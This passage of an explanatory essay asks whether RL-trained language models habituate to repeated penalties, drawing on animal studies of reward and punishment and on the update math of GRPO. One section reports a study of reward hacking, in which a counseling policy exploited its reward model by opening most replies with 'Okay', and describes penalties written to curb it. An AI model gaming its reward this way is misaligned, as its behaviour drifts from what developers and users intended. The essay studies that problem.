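# Do Trained Models Habituate to Repeated Rewards and Penalties?

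## What habituation is, and how a reward reaches a model

Habituation is a simple kind of learning in which a response to a repeated stimulus weakens, then returns after a period without the stimulus. Fruit flies, for instance, jump when a light suddenly goes off, but they jump less and less often if this keeps happening. Biologists have found the same pattern in vertebrates, cultured nerve cells and single-celled organisms, and engineers have built electronic circuits that show it.

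Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training AI models, also depends on repetition. A grader scores what the model produces, and each score makes the model slightly more or less likely to produce similar output. A long training run may apply one fixed reward or penalty thousands of times. Does it have as much effect the ten-thousandth time as the tenth? This is hard to answer, partly because a penalty can lose its visible effect for reasons unrelated to habituation. The most common is that the penalized behavior has almost vanished. A reward also reaches a language model very differently from how a dark flash reaches a fly.

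### The hallmarks of habituation

Thompson and Spencer drew up the classic list of habituation's hallmarks in 1966, and later researchers refined it to ten. The descriptions were verbal and in places loose. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, restate eight of the ten as mathematical conditions. Suppose a stimulus arrives in regular pulses, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let y[k] stand for the peak of the response to pulse k. Only two conditions are necessary for habituation:

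- Decline: y[k+1] ≤ y[k] for every k, with a strict fall over at least the first few pulses.
- Spontaneous recovery: if the stimulus stops after pulse k, there is some number m of skipped pulses after which the next response, y[k+m+1], is larger than y[k].

Recovery can be partial. The other hallmarks describe features that some habituating systems have and others lack.

The list came from experiments in which the stimulus comes before the response and triggers it, whereas a reward comes after the behavior. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) saw no reason in advance to expect this difference in timing to change the rules of habituation, and they turned each hallmark into a prediction about how a reward loses its power to sustain behavior.

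| Hallmark | What happens to the response | Prediction for a reward, from Lloyd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decline (required) | It falls with repetition to a steady level | The animal works less for the reward as a session goes on |
| Spontaneous recovery (required) | It returns at least partly after a pause | The animal works harder at the start of the next session than at the end of the last |
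| Potentiation | It falls faster after several rounds of repetition and rest | The decline is steeper on day five than on day one |
| Frequency sensitivity | Frequent stimuli bring a faster or deeper decline, and a faster recovery | A reward on offer every 10 seconds loses more effect than one on offer every 100 |
| Intensity sensitivity | Weak stimuli bring a faster decline; very strong ones may bring none | Small rewards lose more effect than large ones |
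| Subliminal accumulation | Repetition past the plateau can still delay recovery | Extra time in the session after the plateau lowers effort at the next test |
| Stimulus specificity | The decline is partly confined to the repeated stimulus | A change in the reward raises effort |
| Dishabituation | A different stimulus, usually a strong one, restores the response to the old one | An unrelated novel event raises effort for the old reward |
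| Habituation of dishabituation | The restoring stimulus itself loses power with repetition | The novel event does less each time |
| Long-term habituation | Some of the decline can last hours, days or weeks | Total effort falls over daily sessions and stays down |

The recovery condition excludes a good deal. Imagine a system whose responsiveness simply decays with time, whatever the stimulus does. Its responses shrink from pulse to pulse, so it passes the first condition, but a pause brings nothing back. Smart and colleagues repair this with a memory that leaks:

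dx/dt = βu − αx, and y = u / (1 + x^N)

The stimulus u feeds a memory x at rate β, and the memory drains at rate α. A full memory suppresses the response y, more sharply for larger N. The response shrinks as pulses fill the memory and returns as the memory drains during a pause. If the memory never drains, the response declines without recovering. Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, built a molecular model on a similar principle, in which slow storage exerts negative feedback on a receptor. They found that it captured the main features of neural recordings from a zebrafish larva exposed to repeated looming stimuli.

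Recovery also has to come from the pause itself. In some experiments with nickel oxide, a material that responds less and less to pulses of hydrogen, the response came back only after a counter-stimulus such as a pulse of ozone. Smart and colleagues call this elicited recovery, as opposed to intrinsic recovery. Recovery would also be elicited in a training run where a penalty regained its effect only after an engineer reset something.

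### Adaptation and fatigue

Other processes weaken responses too. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* distinguishes habituation from sensory adaptation, in which the sense organs become less sensitive, and from motor fatigue, in which repetition exhausts the muscles.

Systems biologists use "adaptation" in a stricter sense. A system adapts perfectly if its output returns to a fixed level after the input steps up and stays up. Smart and colleagues show that neither perfect adaptation nor habituation implies the other. Their simplest example is a mass on a spring, with velocity as the output. Under a steady push, the mass shifts and then stops, so its velocity returns to zero with any amount of friction. Under repeated pushes, heavy friction makes the peaks shrink steadily, but light friction lets the mass swing, so a later peak can be higher than an earlier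 one. Because velocity can be negative, unlike a firing rate or a concentration, they repeat the demonstration with a biochemical circuit whose output stays positive. The circuit adapts perfectly when one rate constant is set to either 0.5 or 16, but it habituates only at 0.5. Conversely, the leaky-memory system above habituates to pulses but generally keeps responding above zero under constant input.

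Adaptation describes where the output ends up, while habituation describes how successive responses change. So if a behavior settles at a constant rate while a penalty still applies, that does not show whether the penalty has lost any of its effect.

Researchers usually distinguish habituation from fatigue by testing for stimulus specificity. Tired muscles would respond weakly to everything, so a vigorous response to a new stimulus rules out fatigue. Psychologists use the same reasoning to distinguish habituation to food or water from a full stomach. Long training can leave a neural network slower to learn from anything, which is the equivalent of fatigue in a model.

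### How a reward changes a language model

A language model generates text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a source of answers that each have some probability.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many ways of training such a policy and describes the loop they share. Developers give the policy a prompt, sample one or more answers, called rollouts, and score each one. In mathematics or programming, the score, or reward, can come from software that checks the answer or runs the code. Where no such check exists, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The reward model gives each answer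 a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other.

A raw reward is hard to use by itself, because a reward of 7 is better than usual if the policy usually earns 5 and worse than usual if it usually earns 9. The training method therefore subtracts a baseline, which is the reward expected on that prompt, and the difference is called the advantage. This makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard method, samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a separate network to predict the baseline.

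Then the weights change. Leaving out some safeguards that keep single updates small, the rule is

change in weights ∝ sum over rollouts of A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where x is the prompt, y_i is a rollout, A_i is its advantage and π is the probability that the policy gives it. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way. The loop then starts again with fresh rollouts from the slightly altered policy.

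Many training recipes also tie the policy to a reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually take from just before reinforcement learning began. They do this with a KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times that divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model opened 1% of its replies with "Okay" and the policy opened 60% that way, the opening word alone would add β times ln 60, or about 4.1β, to the penalty on each such reply. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's language fluent and discourages it from exploiting flaws in the reward. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of two open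 models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, left the KL term out.

Preference tuning has a similar goal but takes fewer steps. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh rollouts. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, again using the reference model as the point of comparison. In DPO, a repeated penalty means many pairs in which the rejected answer has the same fault.

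In the standard training loop, the reward does not appear in the text the model reads. It enters only as a multiplier on the change to the weights. When training ends, the loop returns only the policy's weights. They no longer change, and no grader scores the model's later replies. A fly sees dark flashes and can come to respond less to them, but a finished model receives no rewards. Only a reward's effect on the weights, and through them on behavior, could habituate.

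### One penalty, three effects

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model built on the preferences of clinical psychologists. When that reward model was the only source of reward, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. They point out that one such opening is harmless, but that it is a problem when a counselor begins most replies that way.

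In a second run, another language model inspected a sample of rollouts every five steps and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. At step 47 of 200, it added a penalty for conversational filler and listed "Okay, so" as one example. From then on, a reply lost 0.5 from its reward if a judge model flagged it for filler. At 512 rollouts per step, the judge had about 78,000 rollouts left to check for filler.

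GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group's mean, so the penalty affects every reply in the group. Suppose the reward model gives the same score to all 16 replies to a prompt, and four of them open with "Okay". The penalty takes 0.5 from each of those four, which lowers the group's mean by 0.125. The "Okay" replies then have an advantage of −0.375 and the other twelve have +0.125, so the update makes the "Okay" replies less likely and the others more likely. The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, but Baldo and colleagues do not. In practice the reward model probably favored "Okay" somewhat, since the habit spread, and the penalty had to outweigh that preference before it could reduce the habit.

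"Does the penalty still work?" can now mean several things. One is how much one more application of the penalty changes the model. This is the marginal effect, for example the drop in "Okay" replies from one further update with the penalty in place. Of the three quantities, only this one corresponds to y[k], the response to a single pulse.

It may also mean how much the penalty changes the model's behavior while it is in force, which is the standing effect. An experimenter could measure this cleanly by running the same training with and without the "Okay" penalty and comparing the rates of "Okay" at the same step. The two runs of Baldo and colleagues give only a rough estimate, because the second run added 20 different penalties along the way, and any of them might have affected how replies begin.

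The residual effect is the difference that remains after the penalty is removed. Its size depends on whether training continues. If training stops too, the weights are frozen, so the rate of "Okay" replies on the same prompts doesn't change. If training continues on the reward model alone, the old incentive is back and the habit may return.

The marginal and standing effects can change separately. Once few replies open with "Okay", another update can remove few more, so the marginal effect in percentage points is close to zero. The standing effect may be at its largest then, with the habit near zero in the penalized run and at 60% in the other. The penalty could still be holding the behavior down, even though the penalized run's flat curve, viewed alone, might suggest that it had worn out.

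### The probe test

Measuring the marginal effect properly takes an experiment. A simple design, the probe test, gives the same short dose of penalty to an early and a late version of one model:

1. Save a copy of the model when the penalty first enters training, and another after many updates with it.
2. Bring both copies to the same starting rate of "Okay" replies, say 30%.
3. Train each copy for a few updates with the same penalty, the same prompts and the same learning rate (the setting that scales every weight change).
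4. Compare how far the log-odds of an "Okay" opening have moved in each copy.

The log-odds of a behavior with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are a fairer measure of change than percentage points when rates are very high or very low. A fall from 2% to 1% is only one percentage point, but it is a larger change in log-odds (about 0.70) than a fall from 60% to 50% (about 0.41). The choice of measure matters less when the copies start at matched rates, but their rates can still diverge during the probe.

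The matching matters more, as experiments by Clay and colleagues show. They fine-tuned several language models to make versions that produced a certain movie quote more often or almost never, then trained every version with the same reward for producing it. One model, Qwen2-7B, went from producing the quote 3.5% of the time to 99.9%. The version that began at zero stayed there because it never produced the quote and so never earned the reward. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 0.5% to only 10%, while the version fine-tuned to produce the quote more often rose from 14% to 98.7%. None of these models had been trained with the reward before, so habituation cannot explain the differences. Likewise, a late copy that has nearly stopped writing "Okay" would seem unresponsive to the penalty because so few of its replies would be penalized.

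There is no perfect way to match how often the two copies write "Okay". Fine-tuning both until the rates are equal might disturb whatever the test is meant to detect. Choosing prompts on which the copies already agree leaves the weights unchanged. This may work for a common habit, but it could leave very few prompts for a rare one. If both methods gave the same result, that would be more convincing than either result alone.

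The experiment needs a control for the reward model, which keeps making "Okay" more or less likely during the probe, perhaps by different amounts in the two copies. Each copy should therefore have a twin that goes through the same updates without the penalty. The difference between a copy and its twin is the penalty's effect. Holding the learning rate fixed rules out another explanation for a weakening response. Many training runs lower the rate on a schedule, which weakens every update over time, whatever the reward, and produces a decline that never recovers. Baldo and colleagues kept their learning rate constant, so a schedule could not have weakened their penalties.

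A smaller shift in the late copy would satisfy the first condition for habituation, at least roughly, and copies from several points in between would show whether the decline is steady. Testing the second condition requires a rest period. A stored model does not change, so rest has to mean further training without the penalty. The experimenter trains one version of the late copy with the penalty and another without it for the same number of updates, matches their rates again, and probes both. A larger shift in the rested version would indicate spontaneous recovery. More "Okay" replies during the rest would not, because they would show that the behavior had returned rather than that the model had regained its sensitivity to the penalty.

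The remaining variant uses a new penalty. It could target replies that offer the patient a choice between two labeled options, as long as nothing penalized them earlier in the run. Both copies should again start with equal rates of the penalized behavior. If the late copy shifts less than the early one under the "Okay" penalty but just as much under the new one, the weakening is specific to the repeated penalty. If the late copy responds weakly to both, it has probably become harder to train in general, which is analogous to fatigue.

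## What repeated rewards and punishments do to animals

Psychologists can't save a copy of an animal to compare with it later, so they test the same animal repeatedly. They count how often it responds for a fixed reward at the start of a session, at the end, and again in the next session. Some rewards lose much of their effect within half an hour. The effects of punishment vary even more. A mild shock may have little effect on pigeons after a few sessions, but a few shocks at the food dish can keep a hungry cat from eating there for months.

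### Rewards that wear off within a session

Rats working for food or water often slow down as a session goes on. The usual explanation was satiation, meaning the animal became less hungry or thirsty. The psychologist Frances McSweeney documented these declines with her students over two decades and came to suspect that repetition itself was weakening the reward. Lloyd and colleagues, who review this work, call the process habituation of reinforcer effectiveness, where a reinforcer is any event that makes the behavior it follows more frequent.

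Researchers can rule out a full stomach by using a reward that the animal cannot consume. Rats will poke their snouts into a hole more often if doing so turns on a light, and Lloyd and colleagues based their experiments on this. Their first attempt, which they never published, used methods designed for food. Each poke switched off the light in a lit chamber for five seconds, and the rats spent an hour a day there, seven days a week. Poking fell from day to day instead of rising. The researchers now think the sessions were long enough to use up the reward's effect and too close together for it to recover. They also recommend letting rats explore the chamber beforehand, because a change in the light has little appeal when everything else is new too.

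In a later experiment, the rats had ten sessions to get used to the chamber and then ten 30-minute sessions in which a poke could turn on a light for five seconds. Every poke worked on one schedule, while on another a poke turned on the light only about once every six minutes on average. The rats with the scarcer light poked more, whereas hungry animals generally respond more when food comes more often. When every poke worked, poking was highest in the first six minutes of a session and fell reliably within sessions throughout the experiment. On the scarcer schedule, this decline became reliable only from about the fifth session. After the break between sessions, the rats poked more in the first six minutes than they had in the last six minutes of the previous session.

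Those results show both decline and spontaneous recovery, the two conditions required for habituation. The comparison between schedules is harder to interpret, because a rat on the scarce schedule has to keep poking to get any light, and that alone could raise its rate.

To rule out tired muscles, the researchers changed the reward halfway through an hour-long test. Pokes began to turn on a light at the rear of the chamber instead of the front, and the rats poked more than they usually did that late in a session. In another test, the researchers played a loud warbling tone for six minutes in the middle of the hour, and the rats poked more for the original light while it played. The moved light is the more convincing result, because the noise may simply have made the rats more active.

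People behave similarly. In an experiment that Lloyd and colleagues describe, participants clicked a square on a screen to earn food, pictures or remarks such as "good job". Once a participant's clicking had dropped below a third of its initial rate, the experimenters changed the reward, the schedule or just the color of the screen. After that, 89% of the participants who got a change clicked faster.

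Comparing rewards requires a measure that ignores how active the animal was to begin with. Lloyd and colleagues divide a session into equal periods and calculate

habituation rate = 100 × (R_first − R_min) / (R_total × T)

where R_first is the number of responses in the first period, R_min the number in the least active period, R_total the number in the whole session, and T the minutes between the midpoints of those two periods. Suppose a rat makes 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 pokes in five six-minute periods. Its habituation rate is 100 × 32 / (100 × 24), or about 1.3% of the session's responses per minute. A rat that poked ten times as often in the same proportions would get the same score.

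Food seems to lose its effect as a reward more slowly than light does, at least for hungry animals. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that reinforcers lie along a continuum of biological importance, and that animals habituate fastest to the least important ones. They argue partly from reflexes, since a hungry animal stops turning toward a repeated light sooner than it stops salivating to food in its mouth. Restricting an animal's food also makes the taste of food more rewarding. The hypothesis is plausible, but so far the evidence comes mainly from the two ends of the continuum.

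When the reward is food, changing it or introducing a surprise can also help rule out fullness as the only reason that animals respond less. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* cites evidence that different or unexpected outcomes restore declining lever pressing, even when those outcomes require more effort or fill the stomach more. Satiation may still cause part of the decline, but it can't easily explain the recovery.

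### When punishment stops working

Punishment in these experiments is usually a brief electric shock right after a particular response. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* notes that losing a reward can also serve as a punishment. In most of the classic studies, the animal had already learned to work for food, and it kept receiving food after the shocks began.

Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, reviewed this literature and found four outcomes that often appear in turn as the shock gets stronger:

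- Detection: the animal can use the shock as a signal but behaves as before.
- Temporary suppression: the response drops and then recovers completely.
- Partial suppression: the response drops and stays below its old level.
- Total suppression: the response stops and does not come back.

In one of the experiments Church describes, rats learned over 75 trials to run down an eight-foot alley for food. They then made one run a day for 40 days with both food and a shock at the end. Rats that got 75 volts ran about as fast as rats that got none. At 150 volts they slowed down but kept running, and at 300 or 600 volts they stopped within a few trials. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, describes the same four outcomes and thinks differences in intensity help explain why experimenters had reported conflicting results.

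Of the outcomes of punishment, temporary suppression most resembles habituation. The psychologist Nathan Azrin gave pigeons a brief, moderate shock for every peck at a key that also produced food. The birds pecked less at first, then returned to their old rate after a number of sessions, although the shocks continued. The effect of stronger shocks did not wear off like this. In a separate experiment, shocks of 0.6 milliamperes stopped almost all responding, and it did not consistently recover as punishment continued.

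*Recovery of responses during mild punishment* (1966) suggests that mild shocks keep at least some of their effect on pigeons even after pecking recovers. Pigeons pecked for food under two alternating conditions, and mild shocks followed pecks in only one. Eventually they pecked equally fast in both. The experimenters then stopped the food. Pecking died out faster in the punished condition when the shocks continued, but faster in the unpunished condition when the shocks stopped as well. So the shocks could still influence behavior, but the effect didn't show while food kept the pecking rate up.

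Solomon offers another reason why punished behavior recovers. In most of the experiments where suppression was temporary, the animal had no other way to get food, so it had to risk the shock or go hungry. When the animal has an alternative, even a weak punishment can have a lasting effect. In one study, experimenters rewarded animals for taking one route to food, then punished them for it until they stopped, and then opened a new route. The animals never took the old one again. Solomon also raised puppies that got a swat with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and a reward for eating pellets. If offered only horsemeat, the puppies would starve rather than eat it.

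A punishment's starting strength also affects how well it works. Neal Miller trained rats to run down an alley for food over 150 trials. One group received gradually stronger shocks during the last 75 trials, while the other received none. Both groups then got a 335-volt shock when they picked up the food. This shock disrupted the gradually exposed rats much less. Someone who raises a punishment in small steps until it works may therefore need a stronger one than if they had started high.

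Early shocks gave Miller's rats no protection when they came in a different apparatus, so the rats had not simply become less sensitive to pain. However, Church notes that 18 trials of shock in one apparatus made mice less responsive to punishment in another.

Individual animals also differ a good deal in how they respond to punishment. In *Punishment-resistant alcohol intake is mediated by the nucleus accumbens shell*, rats worked for alcohol and received foot shocks as punishment. All of them drank less as the shocks got stronger, but some kept drinking more than others at every intensity. The resistant rats reacted normally to shocks that came regardless of what they did, which suggests that they felt the shocks as much as the others. Seiler, Cosme and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the dorsomedial striatum promotes compulsive behavior*, linked similar resistance in mice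 to dopamine signals in that brain region.

### A reward that teaches less

A shrinking response doesn't have to mean that a reward has worn off. The animal may have come to expect it. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. Let V be how strongly a cue, such as a tone, leads the animal to expect a reward, and let λ be the highest value of V that the reward can support. Each time the reward follows the cue, V changes by

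ΔV = α(λ − V)

where α is a learning rate. (In the full version, α is the product of two rates, one for the cue and one for the reward, and V is summed over all the cues present.) With α = 0.2, λ = 1 and V starting at zero, the first three rewards add 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128. The tenth adds only about 0.027. The reward still works; it only teaches less, because the animal has less left to learn. If the experimenter then made the reward large enough to raise λ to 2, the eleventh would add about 0.22, which is more than the first one did.

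Giving the animal a rest helps to distinguish this from habituation. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V does not change while the animal rests in its home cage, so the next reward would add as little to V tomorrow as it would today. A habituated reward should have regained some of its effect by then.

The two accounts also differ about what happens to behavior while the reward continues. V rises to a plateau and stays there, so a response that depends on V should level off at its highest rate. The rule by itself therefore can't explain why rats poke less and less for a light, or why pigeons start pecking again while the shocks continue, since their expectation of shock should be as strong as ever. In the terms used for language models, learned expectation reduces only the marginal effect of a reward, while habituation to the reinforcer can also reduce its standing effect.

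Wagner later proposed that expectation can cause habituation. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) simulated this theory in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. The model represents a stimulus in memory as a large set of elements, each inactive, active or in a refractory state from which it cannot be activated. A brief stimulus activates 80% of the inactive elements. These soon become refractory and return to inactivity slowly, so a second stimulus 32 time steps later produces a peak of activity about half as high as the first, an effect that fades with rest.

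Over many repetitions, the animal also learns to associate its surroundings with the stimulus. The surroundings then put some of the stimulus's elements into the refractory state before it arrives, which weakens the response further. This part of the decline depends on being in the same place and can last from one session to the next. Miller's results are at least consistent with this, since the rats' tolerance of shock did not carry over from one apparatus to another. In Wagner's theory, then, habituation and learned expectation can both contribute to the decline, and the response recovers partly with rest and partly with a change of surroundings.

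### Prediction errors and tired receptors

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that plays a part in learning and motivation, and the neurons that release it respond much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule would suggest. They fire in a burst when an animal unexpectedly gets juice. Once a sound or picture reliably precedes the juice, they burst at the sound or picture and no longer at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, they fire below their normal rate at the moment it was due. Neuroscientists call this signal a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected.

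The dip when juice is absent shows that the shrinking response to juice is not habituation, because neurons that had merely stopped responding to juice would not be expected to react to its absence. Recordings of the shrinking response alone could be mistaken for habituation. The advantage used to train language models has the same form as a prediction error.

In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, animals worked much less for food after eating as much as they wanted for 30 minutes. Their dopamine response to a cue that predicted food fell immediately, but their response to the food itself did not change. A weaker response to a cue therefore doesn't show that the reward itself has less effect on dopamine.

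Some evidence also suggests that repetition can make cells less sensitive to dopamine. *Behavioral devaluation by local resistance to dopamine*, published by Miner and colleagues in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, studied mating in male fruit flies. According to its abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Thrill Fatigue*, males that have already mated are more likely to break off a later mating when something disturbs them. News stories about "thrill fatigue" were based on this paper and presented reduced sensitivity to dopamine as an explanation for why a second rollercoaster ride is less exciting than the first.

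The mechanism involves a small group of neurons that can end a mating. Dopamine normally restrains them by acting on a receptor called D2. Bradford, in *Dopamine Signaling Makes Flies Lose Interest in Mating*, describes how the researchers worked out what repetition changes:

- They activated dopamine neurons in males that had never mated. When these males later mated, they gave up under stress as readily as experienced ones.
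- They silenced dopamine signaling during a first mating, and the males became less likely to abandon the next one.
- They supplied extra dopamine to experienced males, which did not restore their persistence. A shortage of dopamine was therefore not the problem.
- They reduced the amount of a protein that makes D2 receptors less responsive after use. Earlier matings then no longer weakened later ones.

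The loss of sensitivity is temporary, according to the abstract, and PsyPost's *Scientists explain why nothing feels quite like the first time* adds that it occurred only in circuits related to mating. One would expect habituation to be temporary and specific in this way. But the experiments measured whether a male persisted with a mating under threat, not how much he learned from it. Michael Crickmore, who led the study, suggests in a press release reprinted by AZoLifeSciences as *Discovery Connects Dopamine Receptor Desensitization to Everyday Motivational Fatigue* (2025) that the same process may underlie loss of interest more generally, though the fly experiments don't test that in people.

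### After the reward or punishment stops

Animals usually stop responding some time after the rewards stop, a process called extinction. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats extinction as learning in reverse. A missing reward sets λ to zero, so with α = 0.2 each unrewarded trial removes a fifth of the remaining expectation. But after a rest, the animal often starts responding again without any further reward, as Ivan Pavlov saw in his dogs. Extinction must therefore leave much of the original learning in place, contrary to the rule.

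This is a different kind of spontaneous recovery from the one in the light experiments. A pause after extinction brings back a behavior that is no longer rewarded, whereas a pause in the light experiments restored the effect of a reward that was still available.

The rule also fails for behavior that was rewarded only some of the time. If a reward follows half of an animal's responses, V settles at around 0.5 instead of 1. It should then take 8 unrewarded trials to fall below 0.1, compared with 11 after constant reward. But animals typically keep responding longer after occasional reward than after constant reward. A common explanation is that animals used to long gaps between rewards take longer to notice that the rewards have stopped than animals rewarded every time, which notice almost immediately.

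Punishment can become part of such a pattern. Azrin and his colleague William Holz gave pigeons some sessions with both food and shocks and other sessions with neither. When the food later stopped for good, the birds pecked far faster if their pecks still produced shocks, presumably because shocks had previously come only when food was available. Larger rewards may also make behavior more persistent, but the evidence is mixed. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes an experiment in which students clicked a button for points worth money. After the points stopped, two of the three students who completed the experiment kept clicking longer if they had previously earned more.

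The effect of ending a punishment depends on how much it had suppressed the behavior. Azrin's pigeons, whose pecking had fully recovered while mild shocks continued, sometimes pecked faster than before for a while once the shocks stopped. Church cites other studies in which some suppression remained.

Avoidance can last longer still, because successful avoidance keeps the animal from learning that the danger has passed. A rat that always leaves a chamber when a buzzer sounds never finds out what would happen if it stayed. Punishing the escape does not always stop it. Church describes one rat that learned to run to avoid a shock and kept running indefinitely, even after running became the only thing that produced the shock. Controlled experiments have found less extreme effects, and their results differ. In one, rats that had learned to escape a shock by running took longer to stop if they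 were shocked for running, while another found no average difference.

The effects of punishment seem to last longer in some animals than in others. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, rats checked more often to see which response was correct once mistakes brought a shock. After the shocks stopped, most rats returned to their earlier level of checking, but sign-trackers, which are strongly drawn to cues associated with reward, kept checking at the higher rate.

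The most lasting suppression that Church describes came from punishing animals as they ate. Ten dogs received a two-second shock to the foreleg when they began to eat in a restraining stand. They stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks and did not eat there again during three more days of 20 trials each, so they could not learn whether eating would still bring a shock. Three other dogs, shocked when the food appeared but before they began eating, did not develop this inhibition.

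## How an update changes as the behavior becomes common or rare

When a penalty works, fewer rollouts show the behavior, so fewer receive the penalty, much as the dogs that stopped eating after a shock received no more shocks. When a reward works and almost every rollout earns it, a rollout that earns it scores barely above average. In both cases the marginal effect shrinks during training, even if the model is as easy to change as ever. How fast it shrinks follows from the update rule.

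### The update for a single behavior

Suppose that, on a given prompt, a policy shows some behavior, such as opening its reply with "Okay", with probability p. Each rollout with the behavior gets a reward of c and all others get 0, so the mean reward is cp. With the mean as baseline, a rollout with the behavior has an advantage of c − cp = c(1 − p), and a rollout without it has an advantage of −cp.

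A penalty of size c reverses the signs. A penalized rollout has an advantage of −c(1 − p), and a clean one has +cp.

At any given p, a reward and a penalty of equal size produce advantages of equal size. But the reward makes the behavior more common, so the advantage of a rewarded rollout shrinks toward zero, while the penalty makes the behavior rarer, so the advantage of a penalized rollout grows in size toward −c.

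The gradient term has a similar effect. A language model computes a score called a logit for each possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that sampling an action with probability P and advantage A changes its logit by η(1 − P)A, where η is the learning rate. The logit of an almost certain action hardly changes, while that of a rare action changes by nearly the full ηA. Each occurrence of a rewarded behavior therefore has less effect as the behavior becomes more common. Each occurrence of a penalized behavior has more effect as the behavior becomes rarer, which is the opposite of habituation.

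Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, saw both trends when they trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with GRPO. By step 240, most answers had small positive advantages, while wrong answers had become rarer than before training and had large negative ones. Their version of GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes the negative ones larger still. They also point out that clipping limits how far negative updates can go. Training often takes several steps on the same batch of rollouts, and clipping stops lowering a token's probability once those steps have reduced it by a set fraction.

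To find the effect of a whole update, we also need to know how often each kind of rollout occurs. Suppose one adjustable number, the log-odds of the behavior, determines p. The gradient term is then 1 − p for a rollout with the behavior and −p for a rollout without it. For a penalty, the average over both kinds is

p × [−c(1 − p)] × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × [cp] × (−p) = −cp(1 − p)

For a reward, it is +cp(1 − p). Multiplying by η gives the expected change in the log-odds.

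| Rate of the behavior (p) | Advantage of a penalized rollout | Expected change in log-odds | Groups of 16 with no penalized rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50c | −0.25ηc | almost none |
| 10% | −0.90c | −0.09ηc | 19% |
| 5% | −0.95c | −0.048ηc | 44% |
| 1% | −0.99c | −0.0099ηc | 85% |
| 0.1% | −0.999c | −0.0010ηc | 98% |

When the behavior's rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the update from each penalized rollout becomes about a tenth stronger, but the average update becomes 90 times smaller.

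### Why the last few percent take so long

When p is small, changing the log-odds by some amount changes p by about p times that amount. An average update therefore lowers p by roughly ηcp², and after t updates

p(t) ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + ηct)

where p₀ is the rate at the start. In the long run, p falls as 1/t, and each halving takes about twice as many updates as the one before. If ηc is 0.1 and the behavior starts at 50%, it takes about 130 updates to reach 10%, 1,080 to reach 1% and 10,100 to reach 0.1%.

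*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version. It studies policies with a separate logit for every action and assumes that each update follows the exact average gradient, without sampling noise. The gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible one then shrinks at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and this method can't do better, apart from constant factors. If there are two actions and one carries a penalty of 1, the gap equals p, the probability of the penalized action, and the paper's lower bound is 1/(6t) for large t and learning rates of up to 1. In this setting, a fixed penalty keeps making the behavior rarer without ever eliminating it.

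A reward follows the same curve as the behavior becomes common, with the share of rollouts without it falling as 1/t. When 1% of rollouts have the behavior, the expected update is a twenty-fifth of what it is at 50%. So if the behavior starts out rare, the marginal effect of a fixed reward grows until half the rollouts have the behavior, then declines. Habituation requires a decline from the first few repetitions, so rewarding a rare behavior does not meet even the first condition.

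The slow start can be very long if another rewarded behavior is more common. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those two starting rates, the policy needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. The research group Geodesic ran similar simulations in which two actions earned the same reward. Whichever was more common at the start received larger updates and eventually took over. When the two started out equally common and the updates came from small samples of rollouts, either one could take over by chance.

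Unlike these models, a real network has no separate number for each behavior on each prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes replies to others. Developers also commonly use an optimizer called Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. When gradients shrink slowly, the steps may therefore shrink less. The 1/t curve is a guide to the shape of the decline, not an exact prediction for a particular training run.

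### Groups without a violation

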